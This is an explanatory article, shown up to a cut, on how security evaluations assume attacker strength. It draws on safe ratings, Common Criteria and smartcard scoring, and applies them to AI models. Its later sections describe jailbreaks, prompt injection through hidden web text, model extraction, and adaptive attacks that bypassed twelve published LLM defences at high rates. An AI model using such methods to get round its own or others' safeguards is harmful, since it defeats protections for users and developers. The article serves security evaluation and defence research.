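# Assumed attacker strength in AI security and safety evaluations

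## What it means to assume an attacker

Attacker strength is the skill, knowledge, access, time, equipment and number of attempts that an evaluation grants to whoever tries to defeat a system. Every claim that a system is secure depends on an assumed attacker strength, even if it is unstated. In artificial intelligence (AI), such a claim might be that a chatbot will not help its users build a weapon, or that outsiders cannot copy the model behind it. The safe-making industry has faced the same choice of attacker strength for far longer, and its answer is easier to picture.

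In the United States, the testing company Underwriters Laboratories (UL) rates burglary-resistant safes under the standard UL 687. Its classes run from TL-15 to TXTL-60X6, and Standards.ie, a catalogue of technical standards, lists them all. The letters stand for the means of attack: TL for tools, TRTL for tools and torches, and TXTL for tools, torches and explosives. The number is the time in minutes. X6 means that the testers may attack any of the six sides. For a plain TL-15 or TL-30, they attack only the door and front face, according to *What do safe ratings mean*, a leaflet from the manufacturer Liberty Safe.

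The 30 minutes in a safe's TL-30 rating include only the time a tool is touching the safe, according to the dealer Safe and Vault Store, so an actual burglary can take much longer. Security Safe Store's *Burglary Rating Classification* says the testers succeed if they open the door or cut a six-square-inch hole through it. They have the manufacturer's blueprints, and Safe and Vault Store notes that they may take the safe apart before the test. A TL-30 label therefore means that testers who knew the design and had power saws and cutting wheels, but no torch, failed to get through the door in 30 minutes of tool contact. It does not cover attacks with torches or attacks on the back wall.

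In *Safecracking for the computer scientist*, Blaze (2004) observes that the safe trade defines its adversary far more precisely than computer security does. No safe is impenetrable, so the useful questions are how long entry takes, what it requires and what evidence it leaves. Blaze notes that the US government rates containers at ten minutes or zero against forced entry, but that one rated at zero may hold out for an hour or more in the field. The ratings are lower because the testers work in a laboratory with the best equipment on the market.

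### The parts of attacker strength

The attacker's goal determines what counts as success and how much risk of being caught the attacker will accept. A jewel thief wants to open the safe and does not mind wrecking it, while a spy wants to read the papers inside without the owner ever knowing. Government ratings distinguish forced entry, which leaves obvious damage, from covert entry, which leaves traces that only an expert inspection might find, and surreptitious entry, which leaves none. A Class 5 filing cabinet for classified papers resists forced entry for 10 man-minutes, covert entry for 30 man-minutes and surreptitious entry for 20 man-hours, according to the DoD Lock Program's *Security Filing Cabinets*, a US military buying guide. The same cabinet therefore resists an attacker who must leave no trace for 120 times as long as one who does not mind leaving damage.

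Skill can matter as much as tools. Many dial locks reveal small clues about their internal state as the dial turns, and a practised person can use them to work out the combination without special equipment or damage. UL's ratings account for this, according to Blaze. Group 1 locks should resist an expert for at least twenty hours, while Group 2 locks, which most commercial safes use, are considered secure only against non-experts.

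Time, equipment and number of attempts trade off against one another. A combination lock that uses three numbers on a dial with 100 marks has a million combinations in theory. Blaze counts only about 51,000 to 242,000 that are effectively distinct, because the mechanism tolerates slightly wrong numbers. Nobody could try even the smaller number by hand, but a motor turning the dial can open most such locks overnight or over a weekend.

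The number of tries an attacker gets also matters because an AI model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. If a trick works on one try in a hundred, and the tries are independent, an attacker with ten tries succeeds about 10% of the time and one with 300 tries about 95% of the time. Two evaluators who differed only in how many tries they allowed could therefore publish opposite verdicts.

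That leaves the attacker's knowledge and access. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out AI security's standard vocabulary for these. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its design and training data. UL's testers, who have blueprints, are white-box attackers. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and works through the ordinary interface, as a burglar does with an unfamiliar safe. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, and might know a model's design but not the numbers inside it. Researchers study the white-box case, though it is often unrealistic, to see how a defence fares against the worst adversary. The white-box case also covers adaptive attacks, which an attacker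 designs with knowledge of the particular defence.

The NIST taxonomy lists four kinds of access an attacker can have to systems that generate text or images. With query access, the attacker can send the model requests and read the replies. With training data control, the attacker can add or alter some of the material the model learns from. With resource control, the attacker can change documents and web pages that the model reads while it works. With model control, the attacker can change the model itself. Query access varies by service, because some services return only text and others also return the probabilities behind each word, which give an attacker more information.

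### What there is to attack in an AI system

A language model is a program that produces text in response to text. Its behaviour comes from its weights (also called parameters), a very large set of numbers adjusted during training and stored in a file. Developers add safeguards to stop the model from helping with harmful requests. These can be inside the model, such as training it to refuse, or outside it, such as classifiers (smaller programs that screen requests and answers) and bans on offending accounts. Many models can also use tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code.

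Attackers want different things from these four targets. Vassilev and colleagues sort the goals into four groups. An attacker may want to make the system unavailable to others (availability breakdown), make it perform wrongly (integrity violation), obtain private information, including the weights (privacy compromise), or get around the owner's restrictions on use (misuse enablement). The last group is specific to generative AI. Tools make the other three more serious, because someone who hijacks a model that has tools may be able to run code or steal data. An attacker who is not the user can do this by hiding text in a web page, if the model reads the page and treats the text as an instruction.

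A jailbreak is an input or procedure that makes a model do what its safeguards should prevent. For example, a chatbot might refuse a request but comply when the user puts the same request inside a role-playing story. A universal jailbreak works across a class of harmful requests with little change, such as a fixed passage of text that a user can paste before any question on a forbidden subject. An attacker who finds one doesn't need to find a new jailbreak for each request. Some universal jailbreaks also work on more than one model. Vassilev and colleagues note that attackers can therefore develop them with white-box access to a model whose weights are public, then use them against a closed model that they can only query.

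Model extraction means copying a model's parameters or abilities by querying it. The NIST taxonomy describes how Carlini and colleagues used only queries to recover one layer of the parameters of commercial language models, along with the models' internal width, which had not been public. The term is also used more loosely for collecting a model's answers in bulk and training an imitation on them. Extraction is often a step toward other attacks, because an attacker who learns the parameters can move from black-box to white-box attacks.

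Weight theft means stealing the file that contains a model's weights. An intruder can do this without querying the model, for example by logging in to a developer's server with an employee's stolen password and copying the file. Vassilev and colleagues leave such break-ins to ordinary cybersecurity, so their taxonomy is of little use to an evaluator who wants to rate a developer's defences against them.

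A red team is a group of people or programs brought in to test a system by attacking it. Before releasing a model, a developer might ask chemists to spend a week trying to get dangerous answers from it. In an automated red team, one model writes the attacks, a second receives them, and a third judges whether they worked.

### What a success proves, and what a failure proves

Suppose a tester opens a safe after 20 minutes of tool contact. This shows that 20 minutes are enough for a person with those tools, that skill and those blueprints, though someone may later find a quicker way. If the tester instead gives up after 30 minutes, this shows only that this tester failed when working in this way, and a better method may still open the safe in five minutes.

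The argument fits in one line. Let $A$ be all the attacks that would work on a system, whether or not anyone has thought of them, let $K$ be the ones that people have found so far, and let $c(a)$ be the effort that attack $a$ takes. Since $K$ is a part of $A$,

$$\min_{a \in A} c(a) \;\le\; \min_{a \in K} c(a).$$

The right-hand side is the effort required by the best known attack. A new discovery can lower it but never raise it, as long as the system and the price of tools stay the same. The system's owner wants to know the left-hand side, which testing alone cannot determine.

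Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that in computer security generally, observation can show that a system is insecure but cannot show that an arbitrary system is secure. He adds that, as a result, nobody can refute a claim that some further measure is necessary for security. Failed attacks on a chatbot therefore cannot prove that it is safe, or refute someone who says it needs another safeguard. Evaluators still have to stop at some point, which they set by choosing what attacker to assume.

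Failed attacks still provide limited evidence. If one procedure fails 300 times in independent tries, its success rate is probably below 1%, but that bound applies only to that procedure. Vassilev and colleagues warn that current evaluations "may underestimate vulnerabilities accessible to actors with more time, resourcing, or luck". The *Conference Report* on a 1996 meeting on computer assurance describes an early attempt to measure security as effort. Students tried to break into a computer system, and the expected time was four hours, a figure that depended on the students as much as on the system.

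Blaze doubts that laboratory times mean much as upper bounds for real burglaries, because no burglar works under such favorable conditions. Strictly, the bound holds for an attacker with the same advantages as the testers, and one with fewer may need far longer.

A mathematical proof of security can cover attacks that nobody has tried, but only those that fit its assumptions about the attacker. When NIST was choosing a new encryption standard in the late 1990s, one candidate, DFC, came with a proof of security against certain forms of attack. The *Status Report on the First Round* of that competition describes how other researchers then applied attacks outside the proof's framework to reduced versions of the cipher. DFC's designers conceded that provable security "is not a panacea outside its domain of applicability". Vassilev and colleagues note that the machine-learning methods in wide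 use have no comparable proofs.

### One system, two verdicts

So two people can examine the same object, make no mistakes, and still disagree about whether it is secure if they assume different attackers. A Group 2 lock is secure against a novice, but anyone who has practised the technique can open it without leaving a trace. Schneier (2016), in *Hacking Electronic Safes*, reports that a hacker known as Plore worked out the keycodes of electronic safe locks that carried UL's Type 1 High Security designation, by measuring the power one lock drew and the time another took over its operations. Knowledge alone can be enough to open a lock. In a later post with the same title, Schneier (2025) quotes a researcher who says he can open almost any lock of one widely sold model without special hardware, by using a feature meant for locksmiths.

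The difference between attackers is starker for AI models. A person with query access to a well-defended model gets refusals, while a person with model control can retrain it to stop refusing. The claim "This model refuses dangerous requests" therefore holds only for the attacker with query access, and a developer who publishes the weights gives everyone model control.

A security claim is hard to assess when it doesn't specify the attacker. *Biological Complexity and Cryptographic Secrecy* audits twelve studies that propose deriving secret keys from biological material. It found none of the 24 security claims it examined fully supported, and the lack of an attacker model was one of the recurring reasons. Several studies offered statistical tests showing that a key looked random, but this is not evidence that an attacker could not reproduce the key.

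There are five main views on which attacker an evaluation should assume. Security certifiers rate a product by the easiest attack anyone has found, adding up points for the time, expertise, equipment and other resources it took. Many researchers who build and break defences think the evaluator should assume the strongest attacker, because whatever stops that attacker should stop weaker ones too. Others start from a threat model, a description of who is likely to attack and with what means, and test against those attackers. Those who want to compare systems prefer to put every system through the same fixed test. Some think an attack should count according to how much more harm the attacker could do with it than without it.

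## The view that a system should be rated by its least costly known attack

Security certifiers assume that any product may have a flaw, and that a buyer mainly needs to know how much effort the flaw takes to exploit. An evaluator looks for attacks that work, scores the effort each one takes, and compares the lowest score with the level of resistance the developer has claimed. A product with a flaw still passes if the easiest attack takes more effort than an attacker at that level can manage.

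Most certifiers work under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. In a guide to vulnerability assessment, IPA, Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency, argues that certification fixes the method so that accredited laboratories should reach the same result, whereas commercial testing firms each use their own methods and vary in quality. IPA also argues that the method keeps evaluators from demanding more security than the buyer needs. A flaw that only a well-equipped expert can exploit may be acceptable in an office printer but disqualify a bank card.

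Certifiers can use effort to compare very different attacks, such as a day's work with a very expensive microscope and three months' work with a laptop. The likelihood of an attack would be harder to score. According to Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), the standard's manual for evaluators, an attacker's motivation is difficult to translate into a probability of attack unless it is extremely high or absent. The scoring table therefore leaves out motivation, though it matters when the developer decides how much resistance to claim.

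### From strength of mechanisms to attack potential

The idea is older than the Common Criteria. Around 1990, France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom drew up the Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC). Evaluators using ITSEC rated a product's "strength of mechanisms" as basic, medium or high. A basic mechanism protected against accidental subversion, though a knowledgeable attacker might defeat it. A medium mechanism protected against attackers with limited opportunities or resources. Only an attacker with a high level of expertise, opportunity and resources could defeat a high-rated mechanism.

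ITSEC's rating covered direct attacks on a mechanism, such as guessing a password, but not mistakes in how the developer had built it. The Common Criteria, which replaced ITSEC and its North American counterparts in the late 1990s, at first kept the three grades under the name "strength of function". Merle's conference slides from that period, *Rating Attack Potential for Smartcards*, show them beside a separate scale for vulnerability analysis. Version 3 of the standard dropped the separate grades. Evaluators now consider every kind of attack together, including ones that bypass a mechanism, and rate them all by attack potential, a sum of points that measures the effort an attack takes.

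### How an evaluator calculates the score

The developer first chooses one of five levels of vulnerability analysis, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5. The level determines which attacker the product must resist and how hard the evaluator must search. At AVA_VAN.1, the evaluator only searches public sources for known weaknesses. At AVA_VAN.2, the evaluator also searches the developer's documents, without a fixed plan. At AVA_VAN.3, the evaluator follows up any part of those documents that raises concern. At AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5, the evaluator examines all the design evidence, following a preset plan.

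The evaluator then lists the attacks that might work in the product's intended surroundings and estimates the points for each on paper. Where the estimate leaves doubt, the evaluator tries the attack. Attacks that fail drop out. For each attack $a$ that succeeds, the score is

$$s(a) = t + e + k + w + q,$$

where the five terms are the points for elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the target, window of opportunity and equipment. The Common Criteria values are as follows.

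| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to a day 0; up to a week 1; up to two weeks 2; up to a month 4; up to two months 7; up to three months 10; up to four months 13; up to five months 15; up to six months 17; longer 19 |
| Expertise | layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | unnecessary or unlimited access 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10; none: the attack is not exploitable |
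| Equipment | standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; multiple bespoke 9 |

Elapsed time covers finding the weakness, developing a method and carrying out the attack. A proficient person knows how products of this type behave, while an expert also knows the underlying algorithms and hardware and the techniques for devising new attacks. Several proficient people still count as proficient, and "multiple experts" applies only when an attack requires expertise in separate fields, such as cryptography and the physical manipulation of chips.

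The developer shares restricted information under a non-disclosure agreement. Sensitive information stays within particular teams at the developer, and only a few individuals know critical information. Access is easy if the attacker needs less than a day with the product and fewer than ten samples, and difficult if the attacker needs at least a month or at least 100 samples. Anyone can buy or download standard equipment. Specialised equipment takes some effort to obtain, and bespoke equipment is custom-made, tightly controlled or very expensive.

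The evaluator compares each sum with these bands:

| Points | Effort the attack takes | Levels the product can still meet |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | none |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.1 and .2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.1 to .3 |
| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.1 to .4 |
| 25 and above | Beyond High | AVA_VAN.1 to .5 |

AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2 both require resistance to a Basic attacker, AVA_VAN.3 to an Enhanced-Basic one, AVA_VAN.4 to a Moderate one and AVA_VAN.5 to a High one. A single successful attack within the required attacker's reach is enough to fail the product. With $K$ again standing for the successful attacks found so far, the product passes AVA_VAN.5 only if

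$$\min_{a \in K} s(a) \;\ge\; 25.$$

The band names are easy to misread because they describe the attack rather than the product's resistance. If the easiest attack on a product scores 21, that attack takes High effort, so an attacker with High potential can carry it out. The product therefore resists only attackers with at most Moderate potential and fails AVA_VAN.5.

IPA gives an example in which an expert modifies a tool from the internet and uses it to break into a product within two weeks. The attack scores 2 points for time, 6 for expertise and 4 for the modified tool. It scores no points for inside knowledge, which the expert doesn't need, or for access, which is unlimited, so the total is 12. That is enough for AVA_VAN.2 but not for AVA_VAN.3, so the developer could sell the product as certified at the lower level without fixing the hole.

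Evaluators may choose a value between two entries when a case falls near a boundary, and they may depart from the total when an attack relies on unlikely luck. Guards who patrol a building every few hours can rule out an attack that needs two undisturbed weeks beside the machine. Several weaknesses that each score well may together justify a lower rating, because one can make another easier to exploit. If only an attacker stronger than the required one could exploit a flaw, the product passes and the evaluator records the flaw as a "residual vulnerability".

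### The separate table for smartcards

Evaluators use a different table to score smartcards, the chips in bank cards and passports. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, sets out this table for the EU's certification scheme in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025). The points below come from a February 2025 draft. ENISA's web page *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024, since updated) says that a final version from December 2025 now applies.

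The main change is that evaluators score an attack twice, once for identification and once for exploitation. Identification means devising the attack and showing that it succeeds on one card, which produces a script of step-by-step instructions. Exploitation means using the script to repeat the attack on another card. ENISA's reason is that whoever relies on a certificate needs to know what resources it takes to demonstrate an attack and what it takes to repeat it once someone has published the script online. In the table, the identification score comes before each slash and the exploitation score after it.

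| Factor | Levels and points (identification / exploitation) |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | under one hour 0 / 0; under one day 1 / 3; under one week 2 / 4; under one month 3 / 6; over one month 5 / 8; over four months 6 / 10 |
| Expertise | layman 0 / 0; proficient 2 / 2; expert 5 / 4; multiple experts 7 / 6 |
| Knowledge of the target | public information 0 / 0; restricted information 2 / 2; sensitive information 4 / 3; critical information 6 / 5; critical+ information 9 / impractical |
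| Access to the target | under 10 samples 0 / 0; under 30 samples 1 / 2; under 100 samples 2 / 4; over 100 samples 3 / 6 |
| Equipment | none 0 / 0; standard 1 / 2; specialised 3 / 4; bespoke 5 / 6; multiple bespoke 7 / 8 |
| Open samples, or samples with known secrets | public or not required 0; restricted 2; sensitive 5; critical 9 (identification only) |

The evaluator adds the scores for the two phases. A sum of 0–15 gets no rating, 16–20 is Basic, 21–24 Enhanced-Basic, 25–30 Moderate, and 31 or above High. The names here describe the product's resistance, so a card whose easiest known attack scores 31 resists a High attacker and can pass AVA_VAN.5. *prEN 50764* (2026), a draft European standard for smartcard platforms, covers only the top two levels, AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5.

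The number of samples replaces the window of opportunity because attackers can buy cards and take them home, but often destroy some during the attack. An attack may need too many cards to be practical. ENISA gives a formula for the limit, which for a product with 20,000 units is 1,025 samples for identification and 248 for exploitation. Time can also make an attack impractical. A thief who needs a week to extract a card's individual key gains nothing if the bank blocks the lost card within days, but an attack that takes a year may still be worthwhile if every card contains the same key.

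A shared key also changes how the evaluator scores the two phases. An attacker who extracts the key from one card has no further work to do on the others, because the script can contain it, so the evaluator awards no exploitation points.

Open samples are special chips on which an evaluator can run test programs without the usual protections, which makes it possible to find weak spots quickly without destroying cards. Because they save the laboratory time, its effort is a poor guide to how much effort an outsider would need. ENISA therefore asks for two calculations. The first counts the resources the evaluator used and adds points for the difficulty of obtaining open samples. The second estimates what an attacker without them would need. The evaluator normally uses the lower total. But if the attack is impractical without open samples, and outsiders can obtain neither the samples nor the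 function they expose, the evaluator discards the first calculation.

### Scoring the extraction of an AES key

Thiebeauld (2015), in *Walking through the attack rating methodology to manage the trust*, scores an attack on a secure element, a tamper-resistant chip that stores secret keys. The attacker wants a key for the AES encryption standard. The chip's power draw varies slightly with the data it processes, so the attacker can record the power draw over many encryptions and compare the measurements statistically with guesses about the key. This can recover the key without breaking the cipher itself.

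| Factor | Identification | Points | Exploitation | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | under one month | 3 | under one day | 3 |
| Expertise | expert | 5 | proficient | 2 |
| Knowledge of the target | critical | 6 | public | 0 |
| Access to the target | under 10 samples | 0 | under 10 samples | 0 |
| Equipment | specialised | 3 | specialised | 4 |
| Sum | | 17 | | 9 |

An expert with closely guarded design information needs up to a month to work out the attack. A proficient person with the script can then repeat it in less than a day, without any secret information, but still needs the measuring equipment. Neither needs many chips. The total of 26 is in the Moderate band, so a chip that must reach 31 fails.

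An attacker who follows the script faces only the 9 points for exploitation, about a third of the published score of 26. Another attack could also total 26, with 9 points for identification and 17 for exploitation. It would be easier to discover but harder to repeat, which would make it much less useful to a criminal who wants to clone thousands of cards. A buyer who sees only the word "Moderate" cannot tell the two attacks apart.

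The general table would reverse the verdict on this chip. It gives at least 4 points for the time, 6 for the expert, 11 for critical knowledge and 4 for specialised equipment, a total of at least 25 even if access adds nothing. That rates as Beyond High, so the chip would pass AVA_VAN.5 even though a proficient person can repeat the known attack in a day.

Merle gives three reasons why the smartcard industry wanted its own table: researchers attack smartcards intensively, the state of the art moves rapidly, and powerful attacks are not necessarily costly. Merle also starts from the requirement that products at the top level must resist known attacks, and treats the table as a way to relate effort to the state of the art. In other words, the industry wanted a table whose ratings matched its existing view of which cards should pass.

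### Who agrees the scores

Merle presented the table for a group that began informally as the International Security Certification Initiative and became the JIL Hardware Attacks Subgroup (JHAS). Its members are chip makers, card makers, software developers, evaluation laboratories, certification bodies and service providers. They agree on the table and the definitions behind it, and score well-known attacks as reference points for later evaluations.

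In an individual evaluation, the laboratory proposes the points and gives its reasons. The developer can challenge them, and if the two cannot agree, the certification body decides. According to ENISA, testing a new chip at the top level should take about three person-months, and a laboratory must justify any departure from that. An attack may take longer than the test, so the evaluator estimates the time an attacker would need rather than just recording the time the laboratory spent. Under fixed-time schemes, by contrast, the time allowance is binding.

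The group also influences how the scoring of an attack changes over time. When a laboratory invents a new kind of attack, the time and expertise spent inventing it count toward the attack's score. Once the certification bodies consider the attack mature, that effort no longer counts, even for products that nobody has tested before. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024), the guidance on which ENISA based its text, makes certification bodies responsible for agreeing across countries on when an attack becomes mature. Without agreement, a developer could get a better score for the same chip by applying in a country that still treated the attack as new.

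Vendors have an interest in the outcome, because their products pass more easily when attacks score highly, but they often know best what information an attacker would need and where to buy the equipment. Laboratories and certifiers take part to check them, and a certifier makes the final decision on each product. Thiebeauld, who runs a security-testing company, credits the process with a dramatic rise in the security of products such as payment cards and passports, but gives no figures. Making vendors fix every attack that scores below 31 points would plausibly have this effect, whether or not 31 is the right threshold.

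### Whether adding points makes sense

Critics can object that no theory justifies adding these numbers together, and certifiers concede this. The Common Criteria manual describes its values as "not mathematically proven" and lets certification bodies adjust them for different technologies. It also states that the factors are not independent, since an attacker can often substitute expertise or equipment for time.

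Adding the points assumes that such substitutions happen at a fixed rate. In the general table, an expert who needs one month scores 10 points, as does a layman who needs three months, so two extra months count as much as all the expert's training. This may be reasonable for guessing passwords, but a layman might never manage to reverse-engineer a chip.

The two tables also score time differently. In the general table, points rise roughly in proportion to time, at about one point a week for the first month and then three points a month through the fourth. In the smartcard table, each of the first few points for identification covers a period several times as long as the one before. An attack that takes three months instead of three weeks therefore gains 6 points in the general table but only 2 for identification in the smartcard table.

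The points given for expertise are no more consistent. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) covers products such as tachographs, which record lorry drivers' hours at the wheel. On its scale, an expert adds only 2 points for identification, compared with 5 for a smartcard and 6 in the general table. Because a point has no fixed size, the totals can't show that a tachograph is harder to attack than a bank card.

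The rating can also make an attack with many steps look almost as easy as one with a single step. ENISA requires evaluators to score the whole path once, because scoring each step and adding the results would count the same expert and tools several times. O'Donoghue (2026), in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*, describes an attack on the protected area of a phone's processor that combined four flaws. Each flaw on its own scores 6 to 8 points for identification. Under the whole-path rule, the four together would score 12 for one expert with standard equipment, even if the work took more than four months. O'Donoghue, who chairs a group of attack experts at the industry body GlobalPlatform, notes that most flaws turn out not to be exploitable and that the smartcard method barely covers multi-step attacks.

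Laboratories may also score the same attack differently. Merle lists comparable results among the group's aims but does not measure how much laboratories' scores vary. Small differences in judgement can change a verdict. If a second laboratory decided that a merely proficient person could devise Thiebeauld's AES attack, the identification score would fall by 3 points, and the chip would drop from Moderate to Enhanced-Basic.

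The Common Criteria manual makes a scoring error in its worked example, a login that uses a number of at least four digits, with no repeated digits and no sequences such as 7654. There are 5,026 four-digit possibilities, and the system allows 60 guesses an hour, so an attacker needs about 42 hours on average. The manual assumes a layman with standard equipment, no inside knowledge and easy access, and gives the attack 1 point. Its table gives 2, one for the time and one for easy access. The manual then rates the result below Basic, although the Basic band starts at zero. The login fails at every level either way, but the same one-point error at 24 points would decide whether a product passed.

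Certifiers reply that the scores only need to rank attacks on one technology sensibly, and that shared examples can do this without a theory. They have also left less room for judgement. For smartcards, ENISA classes equipment with a purchase price of up to €10,000 as standard, up to €200,000 as specialised, and above that as bespoke. It rates attackers as proficient if they can follow an existing procedure, and as expert if they can devise or adapt one. A laboratory that is unsure can compare its case with attacks the group has already scored.

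This approach works well for smartcards, where the same specialists have compared attacks for years, but less well where nobody has done this work. Thiebeauld observed in 2015 that no active committee existed outside secure chips and terminals. O'Donoghue complains that evaluators apply the smartcard method to products it never suited because they have few accepted alternatives. For example, the method counts the samples an attacker needs, which matter little when the attacker works over a network and destroys nothing. GlobalPlatform's group, which includes developers, laboratories and certifiers, is now preparing a catalogue of attacks and a rating method that suits software. It is still working out how to treat AI agents that search for flaws, since they could change how much time an attack takes. Anyone who wanted to score jailbreaks would need a similar catalogue and method.

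### What publication does to a score

An attack becomes easier once somebody publishes it. Suppose a researcher posts a procedure for the AES attack, along with the design information behind it. A proficient person might then complete identification in less than a week using only public knowledge. Identification would score 2 points for time instead of 3, 2 for expertise instead of 5, and 0 for knowledge instead of 6. Its score would fall from 17 to 7 and the total from 26 to 16, the bottom of the Basic band, although the chip had not changed. The same 10-point loss would take a card that had barely passed at 31 down to Enhanced-Basic.

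Ruiz Gualda (2009), in *The public domain and the CEM attack potential mismatch*, points out that an attack scoring above the required level leads to no improvement in the product, because the developer has to act only when the score is too low. A flaw can therefore stay in a certified product because it is hard to exploit, then become easy to exploit after it is published, when the product is already in use.

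Ruiz Gualda also argues that laboratories underestimate attackers from the start. Laboratories have limited budgets and varying expertise, while he assumes that outside attackers have unlimited resources and expert skills. The manual of the time did not expect evaluators at the two lowest levels to know particular conference papers or detailed university theses, which attackers were free to read. He writes that "the real world is two steps in front of the CC World". He expects laboratories to do better with products in restricted environments, where attackers have trouble getting access and information, and to struggle with products that anyone can buy and study. He overstates attackers' resources, which are never unlimited, but he is right that they can read material the evaluator skips.

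Private knowledge creates a similar gap. ENISA tells laboratories to distinguish procedures they developed in-house from those available outside, and to score an attack as an outsider would experience it. This is fair to the developer, who should not lose points because the laboratory has practised on similar chips. But a criminal group with as much practice will also find the attack easier than its score indicates.

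Certifiers can answer that a score ought to fall when an attack becomes public, because the attack then takes less effort. The smartcard method also allows for publication, since it assumes that whoever carries out the exploitation has the full script. ENISA calls this the worst case and notes that rival criminal organisations may not share what they know. For Thiebeauld's chip, the 9 points for exploitation already give a rough measure of the effort that would remain after publication.

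This is a better justification for the calculation than for the pass mark, which applies to the sum of both phases. A card can reach 31 largely because its attack is hard to invent, and most of that protection disappears once someone invents the attack and makes it public. A separate minimum for exploitation would fix this, but the scheme has none.

The points for knowledge raise a related difficulty, because they reward secrecy. Critical information is worth 11 points in the general table, almost half of the 25 that AVA_VAN.5 requires. Cryptographers have long held that a system should remain secure when everything except the key is public. A developer who follows that advice by publishing the design gives up these points. ENISA answers that secrecy increases the effort an attack takes, provided the developer can keep the secret. Developers who claim points for sensitive or critical information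 must therefore accept an audit of the sites that hold it.

Scores also take time to fall after an attack is published, because somebody has to notice the attack and rate it again, and certification bodies have to agree on when it has become mature. Until then, a certificate can overstate the effort an attacker needs. Thiebeauld concludes that a certificate is valid only on the day of issue and sees no obvious rule for managing the risk afterwards. Certification schemes try to address this with expiry dates and reassessment.

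## The view that evaluators should assume the strongest attacker

Certifiers lower a product's score after somebody publishes an easier attack. Many researchers in adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, would rather assume from the start that the attacker knows how the defence works and has plenty of time and computing power. They think one test against such an attacker can replace many tests against weaker ones. In their experience, a defence tested only against weak or old attacks looks strong until someone studies and attacks it.

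### Kerckhoffs's principle

The idea comes from the rule in cryptography that only the key needs to be secret. The Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs stated it in 1883, and the American mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened it to "the enemy knows the system". Designs are hard to keep secret because many people work on them and anyone who gets hold of a device can take it apart. A leaked design is also harder to replace than a leaked key.

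An evaluator who follows Kerckhoffs's principle tells the attacker how the defence works, so the attacker can design adaptive attacks. Unlike a Common Criteria evaluator, this evaluator gives the defender no credit for keeping the design secret. The principle sets a harder test for AI models than for ciphers, because the user of a cipher still has a secret key after the enemy learns the design, while most safeguards on language models have nothing like a key.

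### Defences for image classifiers

From 2013, researchers showed that small changes to a picture could make an image classifier mislabel it. The standard way to find such changes uses gradients, which show how the model's output would shift if each part of the input changed slightly. Anyone with the model's weights can compute these gradients.

Developers proposed defences and reported that the standard attacks failed. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) circumvented seven of nine defences from that year's ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They found that some defences made gradients useless to the standard attacks, so the developers' tests had shown only that one kind of attack failed. An attacker who knew the gradients were useless could still easily fool the classifiers with another method.

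### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that researchers forgot this lesson when they turned to language models. The group of fourteen, which includes researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, criticises developers for testing defences against fixed lists of old attacks, or for running a general-purpose attack program on a small budget without adjusting it to the defence.

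One team attacked 12 recent defences, some meant to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in material that the model reads. For each defence, the team chose the methods it expected to work best from gradient-based attacks, automated search, an attacking model that learns from its failures, and human attackers. It allowed a lot of computing power because it wanted to know whether a defence works at all, whereas a certifier would have asked how much effort the attack took.

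Most of the developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a success rate of 2%, and Data Sentinel's had reported that it missed almost nothing. The automated adaptive attacks did far better:

| Defence | What it does | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | marks which text the model should trust | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | repeats the user's request after outside text | 95% |
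| RPO | adds an instruction tuned to block jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | trains the model against prompt injection | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | trains the model against prompt injection | 96% |
| PromptGuard | filters text with a separate model | 94% |
| Protect AI | filters text with a separate model | 90% |
| Model Armor | filters text with a separate model | 90% |
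| PIGuard | filters text with a separate model | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | checks whether outside text disrupts a secret test task | bypassed in every case |
| MELON | runs the model twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The figures for Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and the four filters come from attacks on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini succeeded less often, between 47% and 81% of the time under the same defences. The GPT-5 Mini results also show why old attacks are a poor test. The fixed attack that came with the team's test suite never worked on the model, even with no defence in place, while automated search succeeded against the undefended model 75% of the time. A developer who tested only with the fixed attack could therefore have added any defence and reported an attack success rate of zero.

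The two figures for MELON show roughly how much Kerckhoffs's assumption raises the attack success rate. Keeping the design secret would have stopped 19 more attacks in every 100, but most attacks succeeded even when the attacker didn't know the design.

Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people tried to hijack models without knowing whether a defence was in place. In each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attacked, at least one person succeeded. The program succeeded in 69% of them, with up to 800 queries per scenario. This comparison favours the people, since many of them tried each scenario and the program had only one run. Of the three contestants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the program.

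The team left out systems that decide on their actions before reading any outside text, because its attacks were guaranteed to fail against them in most of the chosen scenarios. The results therefore do not show that every defence fails. Such systems suit fewer tasks, but they show that a defence can pass a worst-case test if its design rules out the attack.

### Models with released weights

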